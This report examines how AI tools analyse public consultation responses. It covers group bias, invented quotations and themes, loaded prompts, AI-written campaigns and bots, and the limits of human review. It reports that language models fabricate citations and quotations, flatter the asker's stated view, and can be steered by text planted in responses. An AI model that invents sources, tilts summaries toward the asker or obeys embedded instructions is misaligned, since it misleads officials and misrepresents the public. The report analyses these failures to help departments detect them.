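Members of a social minority may hold the most common view in a consultation, and people who share a rare view may have no other characteristic in common. A tool could therefore handle rare views badly but treat social groups equally, or do the reverse. Testing whether it treats groups equally requires information about who the respondents are.

In the *Pathways to Work* trial, the Incubator for AI compared answers from people who did and didn't report a disability or health condition:

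| Reported a disability or health condition | Reviewers changed the labels | Average F1 score | Marked "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27.0% | 0.819 | 4.41% |
| No | 27.6% | 0.815 | 4.39% |
| Preferred not to say | 25.8% | 0.808 | 5.80% |

The Incubator concluded that Consult worked equally well for the first two groups. The higher "None of the above" rate among people who preferred not to say was statistically significant, but the overall effect size was far below the usual threshold for a small effect.

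These results are encouraging and draw on a large amount of data, but the consultation was unusual. The margins of error imply that disabled people gave roughly five times as many of the checked answers as people without a disability, so their concerns were likely to become themes. A consultation about road closures, where they might be one respondent in 20, would be a harder test. The single yes-or-no question also can't show whether Consult did worse for a smaller group, such as people with learning disabilities. And since the reviewers started from Consult's labels, they may have overlooked mistakes in every group.

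The Department for Transport tested CAT on more characteristics. It calculated an F1 score for each of 3,612 answers to three survey questions, then used regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language together explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Scores were about 0.03 higher for Asian respondents and those of mixed ethnicity than for white respondents, but this small difference did not appear consistently when the department analysed the questions separately.

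The score was 0.01 lower for people whose main language wasn't English, with a standard error of 0.02. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher, so a large gap is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

The department acknowledges that the test had limits. All the respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, so they probably had reasonable English and computer skills. Only seven had no formal qualifications, and only 11 were aged 70 or over. The human coders may have had biases of their own, and the test covered theme mapping but not theme generation. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* wrongly reported that CAT was systematically less accurate for some groups. The department found no evidence of that, although it said it couldn't rule out bias.

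*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025) compares how language models and trained human coders labelled interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bengali hosts. The language models' errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed. Simpler models that the researchers trained on good human labels made fewer errors and had less bias.

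Errors of this kind can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 30 per cent of tenants and 30 per cent of homeowners in a consultation mention noise. If a tool detects 90 per cent of the homeowners' mentions but only 70 per cent of the tenants', it will report that 27 per cent of homeowners and 21 per cent of tenants mentioned noise. An official might reasonably conclude that tenants care less about noise, and a good overall F1 score wouldn't reveal the mistake.

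Ashwin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the bias across groups, themes and models, as the Department for Transport notes, so its direction is hard to predict and a department can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. The study used older models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, and long interviews with people whose circumstances are probably rare in the models' training text. Most consultation responses are much shorter and easier to interpret. But some respondents write in a second language or about lives that officials know little about, and a department can't learn much from the Prolific test about how CAT would handle their responses.

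Ashwin and colleagues also point out that a department needs good human labels to find out whether a language model is biased, and that once it has them, it may do better to train a simpler model on them. This is more realistic for a long research project than for a consultation that has a 12-week deadline and needs separate themes for each question. A department could still have people label a sample without seeing the tool's output, then compare the tool's error rates for different groups of respondents.

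Language models may also help some people prepare their responses. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) suggests that models could help marginalised groups explain what they need by turning personal stories into structured arguments that decision-makers find easier to use. This could help someone who struggles with formal English, but the rewriting might remove the details that made the story useful.

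Models are much less reliable when they have to guess what people think. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules and asked language models to write their own comments on proposed rules. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched points that real commenters had made. Most models agreed most with government commenters and least with labour unions, and assigning a model a persona didn't remove the skew. This suggests that an agency shouldn't ask a model to predict the public's objections instead of inviting them, because unions' objections would be among the most likely to be missing. The result doesn't show that a summary of real comments would favour the government, because the models were writing comments, not summarising them.

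## Do the summaries invent or misstate what people said?

A summary can also misrepresent people by including something they never said. The middle column contains made-up sentences that a model, or a careless official, might write about Mill Street.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What the responses contain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation or respondent | One mother wrote, "A van nearly hit my daughter outside the library." | Response 1 mentions a pram and a frightening crossing, but nobody reports a near miss |
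| Theme that no response supports | Residents complained about noise. | Nobody mentions noise |
| Reversed sentiment | One resident praised the plan as "another brilliant idea". | Response 9 is sarcastic |
| Qualified statement made general | Closing the street would cost traders a third of their income. | One shop owner earns a third of the week's takings on Saturdays and doesn't claim that all of it would go |
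| Wrong sense of how many | Most residents feared for the shops. | Four of the ten respondents did, three of them in the same campaign wording |

The near miss and the noise are fabrications, because no response mentions them. The other three sentences distort something a respondent did write, so an official who skims the responses will find text that seems to support them.

*From Tokens to Semantics (2026)* lists ten types of error in summaries of financial texts. One of them, merging separate claims, would be easy to make in a consultation. For example, the summary sentence "A wheelchair user relies on the Saturday minibus to reach dialysis" combines responses 6 and 7. Every detail comes from a real response, but no such person wrote in, and the council would think it had one resident to help instead of two.

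People make most of these mistakes too. A tired official can take response 9 at face value or write "most" without counting. But an official who pastes quotations from a spreadsheet is unlikely to make one up. A model is more likely to, because it produces quotations, like the rest of its text, by predicting likely words. When summarising a consultation about traffic, it could invent a quotation from a frightened mother outside a library because such a comment would be plausible there.

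### Errors found in real consultations

The researchers who checked CAT's labels on live consultations told the Department for Transport that it sometimes "read too much between the lines", assigning themes that were related to a response but had too little direct support in it. On Mill Street, for example, CAT might label the hardware shop's response "access for disabled and ill people" because some customers can't carry cement home. In a few cases CAT also got the sentiment wrong.

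Officials who reviewed the lists of themes reported similar problems, including themes that the responses didn't support. One asked the department to warn reviewers to look out for such errors.

The department can't say how often CAT invents a theme, because nobody checked whether the responses supported the themes in the blind test that had no human match. There were probably a hundred or more such themes across the 11 questions. A researcher could have separated the invented themes from points the human coders had missed by looking for one supporting response for each theme.

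English councils have tried PlanAI, a tool that summarises responses to local plans, the documents that set out where building can take place. The housing ministry reports in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026) that some summaries at first didn't show which issues had drawn many responses and which had drawn few, so staff had to adjust the model's settings. The London borough of Greenwich also found that the tool had linked some comments to the wrong policy, especially where policies overlapped. Linking a comment to the wrong policy makes even an accurate summary of it misleading.

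The ministry still considers the pilots a success. PlanAI cut the analysis time in the first trial from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, although some councils needed two to three weeks to prepare the data and get usable results. The ministry advises planners to treat the output as a very good first draft.

### How often models make unsupported statements

The Consultation Institute describes the evidence on using AI to analyse consultations as "currently very limited". Neither CAT's evaluation nor Consult's gives a figure for how often the tool invents statements in prose, because both tools mainly produce labels. The closest figures come from related tasks.

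Spangher and colleagues studied American rulemaking by using models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3, to extract individual points from public comments and match them to rules and agency replies. People reviewed 50 labels from each of 11 steps and accepted 95 per cent. If the same rate applied to all 13.6 million points the models extracted, about 680,000 would be wrong.

Agreement was lower in two smaller, blind tests in the study. People agreed with the model on 87 per cent of 52 pairs of claims and on 80 per cent of 70 judgements about whether an agency had adopted a commenter's wording. The tests covered different kinds of label, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap.

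Models do worse when they write prose. *Not Wrong, But Untrue (2025)* tested three tools with questions about a set of documents, and 12 of the 40 answers contained something invented. The rate was 40 per cent for both Gemini and ChatGPT but 13 per cent for NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers. The test was small, and if all three tools had been equally reliable, NotebookLM would still have done this well by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

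The errors also tended to cluster in the same answers. Faulty answers from Gemini contained four inventions on average, and those from NotebookLM three. An official who finds one invented detail in a summary should therefore check the rest more carefully.

Draft replies to comments carry an extra risk because they often cite the law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model invented or misquoted 34.7 per cent of the laws and precedents it mentioned. When researchers gave it worked examples and the relevant law, the rate fell to 22.8 per cent.

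A summary can also change the tone of what people wrote without inventing anything. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content (2025)* tested summaries of media interviews and Amazon reviews. The reviews are closer to consultation responses because they are short opinions from ordinary people. Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo changed the framing, for example from neutral to positive, in about 15 per cent of cases. Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, did so in 34.5 per cent.

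*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) tested 27 summarisation models on news articles and found slanted summaries even on science and public health topics. The usual measures of summary quality largely miss this kind of change, so a department can't rely on them to detect it.

Much better models have replaced most of those in these tests, so current error rates are probably lower. But even a low rate adds up over a long report. If 1 per cent of statements were wrong and errors were independent, a report with 100 statements would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Because errors cluster, the true chance would be somewhat lower, but the reports with errors would contain more of them.

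### Invented sources in government documents

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a report that cited academic work that doesn't exist and included made-up quotations attributed to a federal court judge. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI, according to Fortune (2025). The firm said the corrections didn't affect its findings, and it refunded part of its fee. Deloitte also admitted to errors in its summary of a court case, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described similar allegations about a health report for a Canadian province.

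In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy about two weeks after publishing it for public comment. WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026) reported that the draft's bibliography contained sources that don't exist. Malatsi admitted that his department had failed to spot them, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). The fake sources were in the draft itself, not in a summary of public comments.

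None of these cases concerned a summary of responses, but this is only weak evidence that such summaries are free of invention, because outsiders would find it much harder to notice. Anyone can look up a judgment or an academic paper, but outsiders can't check a made-up quotation from "a Mill Street resident" unless the council publishes the responses. Canada's industry ministry published its experts' reports but, as Michael Geist points out, not the public's answers, so a reader couldn't catch an invented public opinion.

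### How the wording of a request can tilt the result

A model can also misstate responses because of how an official words the request. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines an American agency that tells a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments" rather than "respond to each comment". On Mill Street, the neutral request might produce a reply that accepts the wheelchair user's point and suggests a taxi bay. The loaded request would produce arguments against a bay, and the council might never consider whether it was a good idea.

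Managers could always tell junior staff to write a rebuttal, but Aida argues that an employee may develop doubts while writing it, and a model won't bring those doubts to the manager. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* gives a partial counterexample, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standing instruction to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. But most replies to comments are about matters of judgement, where a one-sided case needn't contain anything false.

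Language models tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy (2026)* measured how answers changed when the asker stated an opinion first. When the opinion was wrong, appeals to unity had the largest effect on nearly all the models. The test used questions with correct answers, so it doesn't show how far a summary of public opinion would shift. Still, an official who writes "We're confident that residents back this, please summarise their responses" unnecessarily risks getting a summary biased towards that view.

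In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could skew findings based on language models' labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models, then used the labels to test claims about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on the economy than Labour ones. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions, a person could have reversed a true difference in 68 per cent of cases and hidden it in 98 per cent.

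The risk was lower when nobody was trying to cheat, but the best models tested still led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. Most of these errors were failures to detect a real difference. The wording of the instructions explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the risk of accidental error, which depended much more on how clear the difference was.

These percentages don't carry over directly to consultation reports, which rarely use formal tests of statistical significance. But a department could still manipulate its results by trying five sets of instructions and publishing the counts it liked best, and the table would look no different from an honest one.

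New Zealand has published the instructions used in a real consultation. The Ministry for Regulation (2025) received 22,821 submissions on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill. A contractor used a language model to initially classify each one as supporting, partly supporting or opposing the bill, or as unclear, following the ministry's rules. Staff also read a sample of 939 submissions to analyse their themes, according to RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025).

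Under those rules, a submission counted as opposition if it said only that regulation was fine and nothing needed to change, or if it supported the submissions of certain named critics. The instructions listed 17 additional situations that counted as opposition and had no similar list for support. The proposal was the government's own, so this imbalance doesn't look like an attempt to exaggerate support. The ministry may have added rules as it found opponents whom the model had misclassified.

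The rules sometimes conflict. Someone who rejected a key part of the bill, but not the whole of it, counted as "oppose" under one rule and "unclear" under another. Human coders would have had the same difficulty, but they could have asked the ministry what it meant. A model would have chosen a label without asking, and that choice would have affected the published balance of opinion.

### Checks on a summary and what they miss

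The simplest check is to have ordinary code search the responses for every quotation, character by character. This costs little and would catch the mother and the van immediately. It can raise false alarms, for instance if the model has corrected a spelling mistake or changed the style of an apostrophe, but a person can deal with those quickly.

However, an exact quotation can still be misleading. "Another brilliant idea from the council" matches response 9, and "I don't mind about the cars" matches response 7, although the writer of response 7 goes on to explain why the closure would be a problem. The search also doesn't check claims without quotation marks, which make up most of a typical summary.

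Checking that a quotation appears in a response also can't show whether the respondent's own chatbot made it up. Global Research's *What do we do when ChatGPT writes in?* describes people who submitted their entire conversation with ChatGPT. In these conversations, the chatbot expanded one-line requests into several paragraphs and added details that the person had never mentioned. The company sells consultation analysis by people, so it has an interest in this argument, but the conversations are good evidence of how this happens.

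A department can also require a response number after every claim. PlanAI's reports link individual points to the submissions behind them, according to Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, one of the tool's developers. An official who doubts a claim can then read the responses it cites, and can see when a claim about "many residents" cites only two.

Models can also invent the numbers in citations. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors (2026)* describes a scholarly question-answering system that cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a document with four tables. The experts who tested it rarely noticed faulty citations, and one spotted an error only because the system had got that expert's own name wrong. Code can easily reject a reference to response 14 when only ten people replied, but a person or a model has to read response 4 to tell whether it supports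 a claim about disabled access.

A second model could check the summaries. The method in *FECT (2025)* breaks a statement into parts, then checks each part and the connections between them against a transcript. Given the claim that a wheelchair user takes the minibus to dialysis, it would find a wheelchair user and a minibus in the source, but nothing connecting them.

The checker in *From Tokens to Semantics* runs two separate checks on a summary, which fails if either finds an error. Suppose a department ran both checks on each statement in a 200-statement summary, and ten statements were wrong. If each check independently caught 70 per cent of the wrong statements and flagged 5 per cent of the correct ones, together they would catch about nine errors and flag about 19 correct statements. An official would then have about 28 statements to look up instead of 200.

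This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the same model does both. A model that misses the sarcasm in response 9 will probably miss it again. Statements about numbers are also hard to check, because no single response can confirm a claim about "most respondents". The department would need to compare the claim with a count.

### Why labels leave less room for invention

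Labelling prevents many of these errors because the model can only choose from a fixed list, so it can't return a made-up quotation, a new theme or a resident who doesn't exist. It can still label a response wrongly, but "four of the ten" can't turn into "most", because code counts the labels.

Theme generation doesn't have this protection, since the model writes the titles and descriptions in its own words. If "noise" gets onto the Mill Street list and the official doesn't delete it, the mapping should expose the mistake because no responses mention noise. But the model might infer a noise complaint from response 8, which describes 212 cars an hour passing a playground, and assign the theme to it. The council would then have a theme that nobody raised, with a count of one and a real response listed under it.

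The list also needs a "none of these" option. In one example in *FECT*, researchers asked a model what a customer had called about, but the recording contained only a voicemail. The model replied that the call was about "the management system". Similarly, a tool that has to give every response a theme would assign one to "Mend the potholes first" even if none fitted.

The official still has to turn the table of themes into a report. If they paste the table into a chatbot and ask for three readable paragraphs, the model is writing free prose again, and this time it may not have access to the responses.

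## Can campaigns and machine-written responses distort the result?

A tool can label every response correctly and still mislead officials if one organisation is behind many of the responses. A table of themes is especially easy to distort in this way because it ranks points by how many responses mention them.

### How extra responses change the counts

Lost trade is the most common theme in the Mill Street consultation, raised in four of ten responses, but three of those four share a campaign's wording. Without those three, cleaner air would come first, with two of seven. The campaign's organiser could also ask a chatbot to write 20 more objections from invented residents, such as a baker who expects to throw away bread and a grandfather who plans to shop at the retail park instead. If all 20 mentioned lost trade, the theme would appear in 24 of 30 responses, or 80 per cent. The two people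 who raised disabled access would fall from 20 per cent of responses to 7 per cent.

The council could easily spot that responses 4 and 5 are identical. Software that compares wording would also catch response 6, which adds a sentence to the same text. Neither check would catch the 20 new objections, because each has its own story and phrasing. Before language models, an organiser had to pay writers or persuade real people to write to get that much variety. A language model can now produce it for little more than the cost of sending the same letter 20 times.

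Invented responses can also change the list of themes. If five of the invented residents complain about deliveries, the tool will probably propose a theme for deliveries, and an official who checks a sample may well find a response that supports it. A response may contain text meant to influence the model, which CAT's developers list as a risk they are still testing.

Campaigns and machine-written responses pose less risk to an official who wants reasons than to one who wants a count. The council can judge whether a taxi bay would work no matter who suggests it, and repeating a weak argument doesn't strengthen it. Invented evidence is more dangerous than repetition, since a false traffic count for Orchard Road could mislead the council until someone counted the cars.

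### Fake responses without language models

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received more than 20 million (Marcum and Paine, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, 2026). New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had sent about 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without their consent. A college student who supported the rules had sent another 7.7 million under invented names. In 2023 New York fined some of the firms that had helped the telecom companies. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies That Helped Telecom* (2023) notes that some of the names used belonged to dead people.

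The best-documented British case is the 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping, whose free-text responses the health department sorted with topic modelling. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. Officials judged that 90,835 of them (76 per cent) came from bots, programs that fill in forms automatically, and analysed only the remaining 27,921.

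The department described its detection methods only in general terms. The suspect data didn't fit the route a person takes through the online form. Many of the responses were duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a few IP addresses, which identify internet connections.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath got more detail through a freedom of information request. Their study, summarised in the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), found that the bots had concentrated on one question, about restricting disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives further figures from the study. None of the 90,835 bot responses contained free text, and all but two answered only three questions. Over 99.9 per cent opposed the restrictions. If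 officials had counted these responses, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but without them 79.6 per cent were in favour.

Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the department's classification because the department refused to release the technical data behind it. They also couldn't establish who had sent the responses. *The Guardian* attributed them to AI bots, but the study describes them only as automated, and a program doesn't need a language model to tick boxes.

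Because the bots wrote nothing, they could have reversed the tick-box result without affecting any theme. The department detected them from how they filled in the form. A more careful operator could have had bots complete the whole form at a human pace, from many addresses, with a different written answer each time. The department's checks worked well against a crude attack, but that is weak evidence that they would work against a careful one. Officials also excluded only responses they considered "unambiguously" automated, which protects real people from wrongful exclusion but may have let some doubtful responses through.

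Small consultations are much easier to distort than large ones. Someone would have had to add about 16,500 undetected opposing responses to the 27,921 vaping responses to turn 79.6 per cent support into an even split. With 300 genuine responses and the same level of support, about 180 would be enough, and they would be far less conspicuous than 90,000.

### Campaigns that use AI to write

In the clearest recent example of AI-written responses, real people used a cigarette maker's online tool to write them. In 2026 the European Commission received over 80,000 responses to a consultation on tighter tobacco rules, whereas 97 per cent of its consultations of this kind draw fewer than 1,000. Philip Morris had put up posters in tobacco shops with codes linking to the tool. According to Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation with*, the tool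 offered about 50 ready-made answers, almost all opposed to stricter rules. Its AI then helped users write a first-person text that they could send to the Commission.

Two Dutch news organisations, NOS and Pointer, ran about 65,000 of the responses through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 71 per cent of the 786 Dutch responses as AI-written. Torbidoni quotes Pointer's figure of 35 per cent for all 15 countries tested, while DutchNews gives about 30 per cent in *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026). In a Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, Synhaeve (2026) stated that British American Tobacco used a tool similar to Philip Morris's.

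A detector can't show that the senders were invented or insincere, although DutchNews calls the responses fake. Philip Morris argues that users could edit the text and decided for themselves whether to send it. Someone who struggles to write might also use a chatbot to express a strongly held view. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one human text in a hundred would have flagged roughly 400 human-written responses among the 65,000.

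The company's defence doesn't remove the distortion. Dutch lung specialists complained that the tool helped opponents of the rules build their arguments and offered nothing to supporters. A shared letter is one-sided too, but anyone who reads two copies can see that they have the same origin. AI-written responses may look independent, so officials may treat one company's arguments as evidence that many people reached the same view separately. The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses, but that will be difficult if it can't tell which responses came from them.

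Comparing responses by meaning instead of exact wording can reveal some of these links. *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026) used similarity analysis on about 18,500 responses to an earlier EU consultation on tobacco tax. But honest people who share a concern also write similar responses, which is how themes arise. If officials set the similarity threshold too loosely, they could mistake a popular opinion for a campaign.

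A surge of responses doesn't prove manipulation. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* says a Commission official suspected coordination in the tax consultation. Thousands of mostly anonymous responses had arrived in its final hours, along with apparently fake ones in the names of public health experts. A writer in The Critic replied that 18,480 responses were few for a tax affecting tens of millions of people, and that 4.6 million people had answered an EU consultation on daylight saving time in 2018. The turnout alone is unremarkable for a tax that affected people's daily lives, but the impersonation of experts, if confirmed, would be much stronger evidence of manipulation.

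### American state and local regulators

In the recent American cases, there is stronger evidence that campaigns misused people's names than that they used AI. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for greater Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that a public affairs consultant had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The consultant's firm also worked for the parent company of the local gas utility.

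A *Los Angeles Times* report reprinted by Government Technology said CiviClick's platform had generated the emails. The company's founder denies using AI in this campaign, although CiviClick sells AI that personalises messages. Regulators' staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two confirmed sending the emails, and three knew nothing about them. With so few replies, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. People whose names were misused may also have been more likely to reply.

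Similar complaints followed a campaign against air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people told a newspaper that they had never sent the emails that carried their names. The firm behind the campaign also advertises its use of AI.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, examined all 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise*, reports his findings:

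| Comments | What Torrez found |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 10,600 | The same letter of support, from about 9,000 internet addresses |
| About 4,700, mostly opposed | All from 17 internet addresses |
| 22 | In the names of officials, local governments and organisations, all from one computer |

Torrez didn't report that AI had written any of the comments, and he stressed that his findings didn't establish who was responsible or what they intended. Either address count could mislead on its own. The nine thousand addresses may not represent thousands of separate supporters, because residents had already complained that their names appeared on supportive comments they hadn't agreed to. Bots could explain the seventeen addresses, but so could a group that collected signatures from its members and submitted them from its own office. Torrez asked the state's environment department to set the flagged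 comments aside, mark them "unverified" and consider reopening the comment period if it couldn't verify them.

### Ways to count a campaign

People who sign a shared letter normally hold the view in it. The letter may help someone who lacks the time or confidence to write their own, and an organisation may explain a proposal more clearly than the official document does. During the *Pathways to Work* consultation, other organisations' surveys let disabled people discuss matters that the government's questions left out. Discarding such responses would exclude real people's views because they had help expressing them.

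Campaigns can also come from both sides and outnumber everyone else. In the UK's 2012 consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came through campaigns. About 428,000 of these opposed plain packaging and 238,000 supported it. A department would have missed the campaigns on both sides if it had analysed only the other 2,444 responses, and would have learned little about the reasons given in those 2,444 if it had pooled all the responses.

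On Mill Street, the method of counting determines which theme comes first:

| Method | Lost trade | Cleaner air | Disabled access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every response | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Count the shared letter once, keeping the sentence about the minibus | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Report the campaign separately | 1 of 7, plus 3 campaign responses | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7, plus 1 campaign response |

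Counting a campaign letter once suits an official who is collecting reasons, because extra copies add no new ones. Counting every signature shows how many people the campaign mobilised, but it gives more weight to the best-organised groups. Reporting campaign responses separately preserves both the reasons and the numbers, and lets readers see how much of a theme's support comes from one source. This takes more space, and officials still have to decide which responses belong to the campaign.

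Removing repeat responses from the same person is less controversial. The Scottish Government's *Vaping products* reports that analysts of a 2022 consultation on vape advertising kept only each person's latest response. This affected five people in a consultation with 768 responses. The rule keeps shared letters sent by different people, but analysts need to know who sent each response to apply it.

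The Independent Water Commission combined these approaches when it merged two of its four campaigns into the main analysis and reported on the others separately. This made sense because people who answer an open question in their own words give analysts more information than people who submit a template. But a reader who sees only the combined percentages can't tell how much of the support for a theme came from the two merged campaigns. Campaign answers also need their own accuracy checks, since Consult's scores on those from *Pathways to Work* varied widely.

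American agencies have advice on this from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. Its 2021 recommendation, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, covers three problems:

- **Mass comments:** agencies may publish one copy of identical comments, but the total they report should include the copies they don't display.
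- **Computer-generated comments:** where feasible, agencies should flag these or store them separately, and record that they have done so.
- **Falsely attributed comments:** people should be able to ask an agency to remove their name from a comment they didn't send, or to remove the comment.

Treating false names separately is useful, because using someone's name without permission is dishonest even if a person wrote every word. The advice on computer-generated comments is now less useful. It predates ChatGPT, and an agency can flag only the comments it recognises as machine-written. The advice is also hard to apply to the Philip Morris campaign, in which real people may have agreed with text that a machine wrote.

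The reported number of people behind a comment can be unreliable. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the main US government site for comments, could state how many people the comment represented, up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and the displayed comment count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a rule about research grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The government has since removed the question from the form.

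Marcum and Paine point out that US law requires agencies to consider the content of comments but not their number. Large totals still attract press coverage and are becoming more common. Regulations.gov published an average of about 279,000 comments a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The Administrative Conference has started a project on how agencies process comments and asked the public for information in October 2026.

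## Does human review catch errors, and what is lost if officials stop reading?

A missed theme or a wrong label does little harm if someone corrects it before the report reaches a minister. Governments rely on this when they say a human stays "in the loop". But people can step in at five points, and each gives them a chance to catch different mistakes.

| Point | Consult | CAT | A mistake someone could catch on Mill Street |
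|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the themes | Policy team must sign off the list | Officials must review the list while reading a sample of responses | A theme about noise, which nobody mentioned |
| Checking the labels | Officials should check the results before using them in a report | Optional | "Safer walking" assigned to the response about potholes |
| Choosing quotations | Officials can search the responses on a dashboard | Officials read responses to find typical ones | Sarcasm quoted as praise |
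| Writing the report | Officials | Officials | "Most residents" when the count is four out of ten |
| Deciding | Ministers or officials | Ministers or officials | Very little, unless they ask to see the responses |

Reviewers at each stage depend on what the earlier stages produced. An official approving the themes can't spot wrongly labelled responses, because the tool hasn't labelled any yet. A minister who sees only the report can't know that it leaves out comments about the dialysis minibus.

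### Why CAT's label check is optional

The Department for Transport makes the label check optional because it wants staff to spend their limited time on the themes and the final report. It accepts some wrong labels because its reports are meant to describe only broad proportions, and a common theme isn't necessarily the most important to a decision.

This is reasonable for a report that says only that lost trade was a dominant concern. The department also cites CAT's accuracy scores and confidence intervals, but these are weaker support. The best scores come from reviewers who had already seen CAT's labels, and the intervals don't account for labelling errors.

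Officials use labels to find responses to read as well as to count them. If CAT leaves the disabled access label off response 6, which is about the minibus, an official who opens that theme will see the wheelchair user's response but not response 6. The official may then summarise what they read fairly but miss half of what residents said about disabled access.

### How long the checks take

The median check in the *Pathways to Work* trial of Consult took 19 seconds, and each of the 125 reviewers did roughly 840 on average. The Incubator for AI found that they spent longer on longer answers:

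| Time per answer | Average length of answer | Average number of label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 14 words | 0.40 |
| 10 to 20 seconds | 33 words | 0.53 |
| 30 to 40 seconds | 52 words | 0.69 |
| Over a minute | 70 words | 0.72 |

Reviewers made changes even in their fastest checks, so they weren't simply clicking through. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 33-word answer takes eight seconds to read. A reviewer who checked it in 15 seconds had seven left to compare it with a list that for some questions included a dozen common themes as well as rarer ones. That is probably enough time to spot a plainly wrong label, but not to consider whether a remark about a taxi is really about disability.

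CAT's theme review is slower, averaging 160 minutes per 100 responses, or about a minute and a half each, although individual estimates ranged from 45 minutes to five hours. The reviewers were doing a different job, which included deciding whether two themes overlapped or whether a theme about accessible travel should be split by type of transport. They often wanted to discuss these choices with a colleague.

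### Which errors do reviewers notice?

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many of them people find. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's suggested figures, so they knew which were wrong.

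Participants rejected 82 per cent of figures with a simple slip, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the task's rules to see the problem, they rejected only 31 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. Participants who didn't understand the rules were therefore judging figures by how they looked, rather than approving everything they saw.

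In a consultation, labelling a response about noise as one about parking resembles the simple slip. Choosing a label that fits the theme's title but not its full description is closer to the rule-based error. Policy staff who wrote the description should do better than strangers recruited online, but a large team of temporary reviewers might not.

Beck and colleagues also tried to change how carefully people checked. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, and neither did showing three wrong suggestions at the start. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected slightly fewer, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy barely changed. Consult's reviewers have a similar but mild incentive to accept its labels, since they can save them as they stand but need an extra step to change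 one.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. A department that asks for volunteers to try a new tool may therefore get the people least likely to notice its mistakes.

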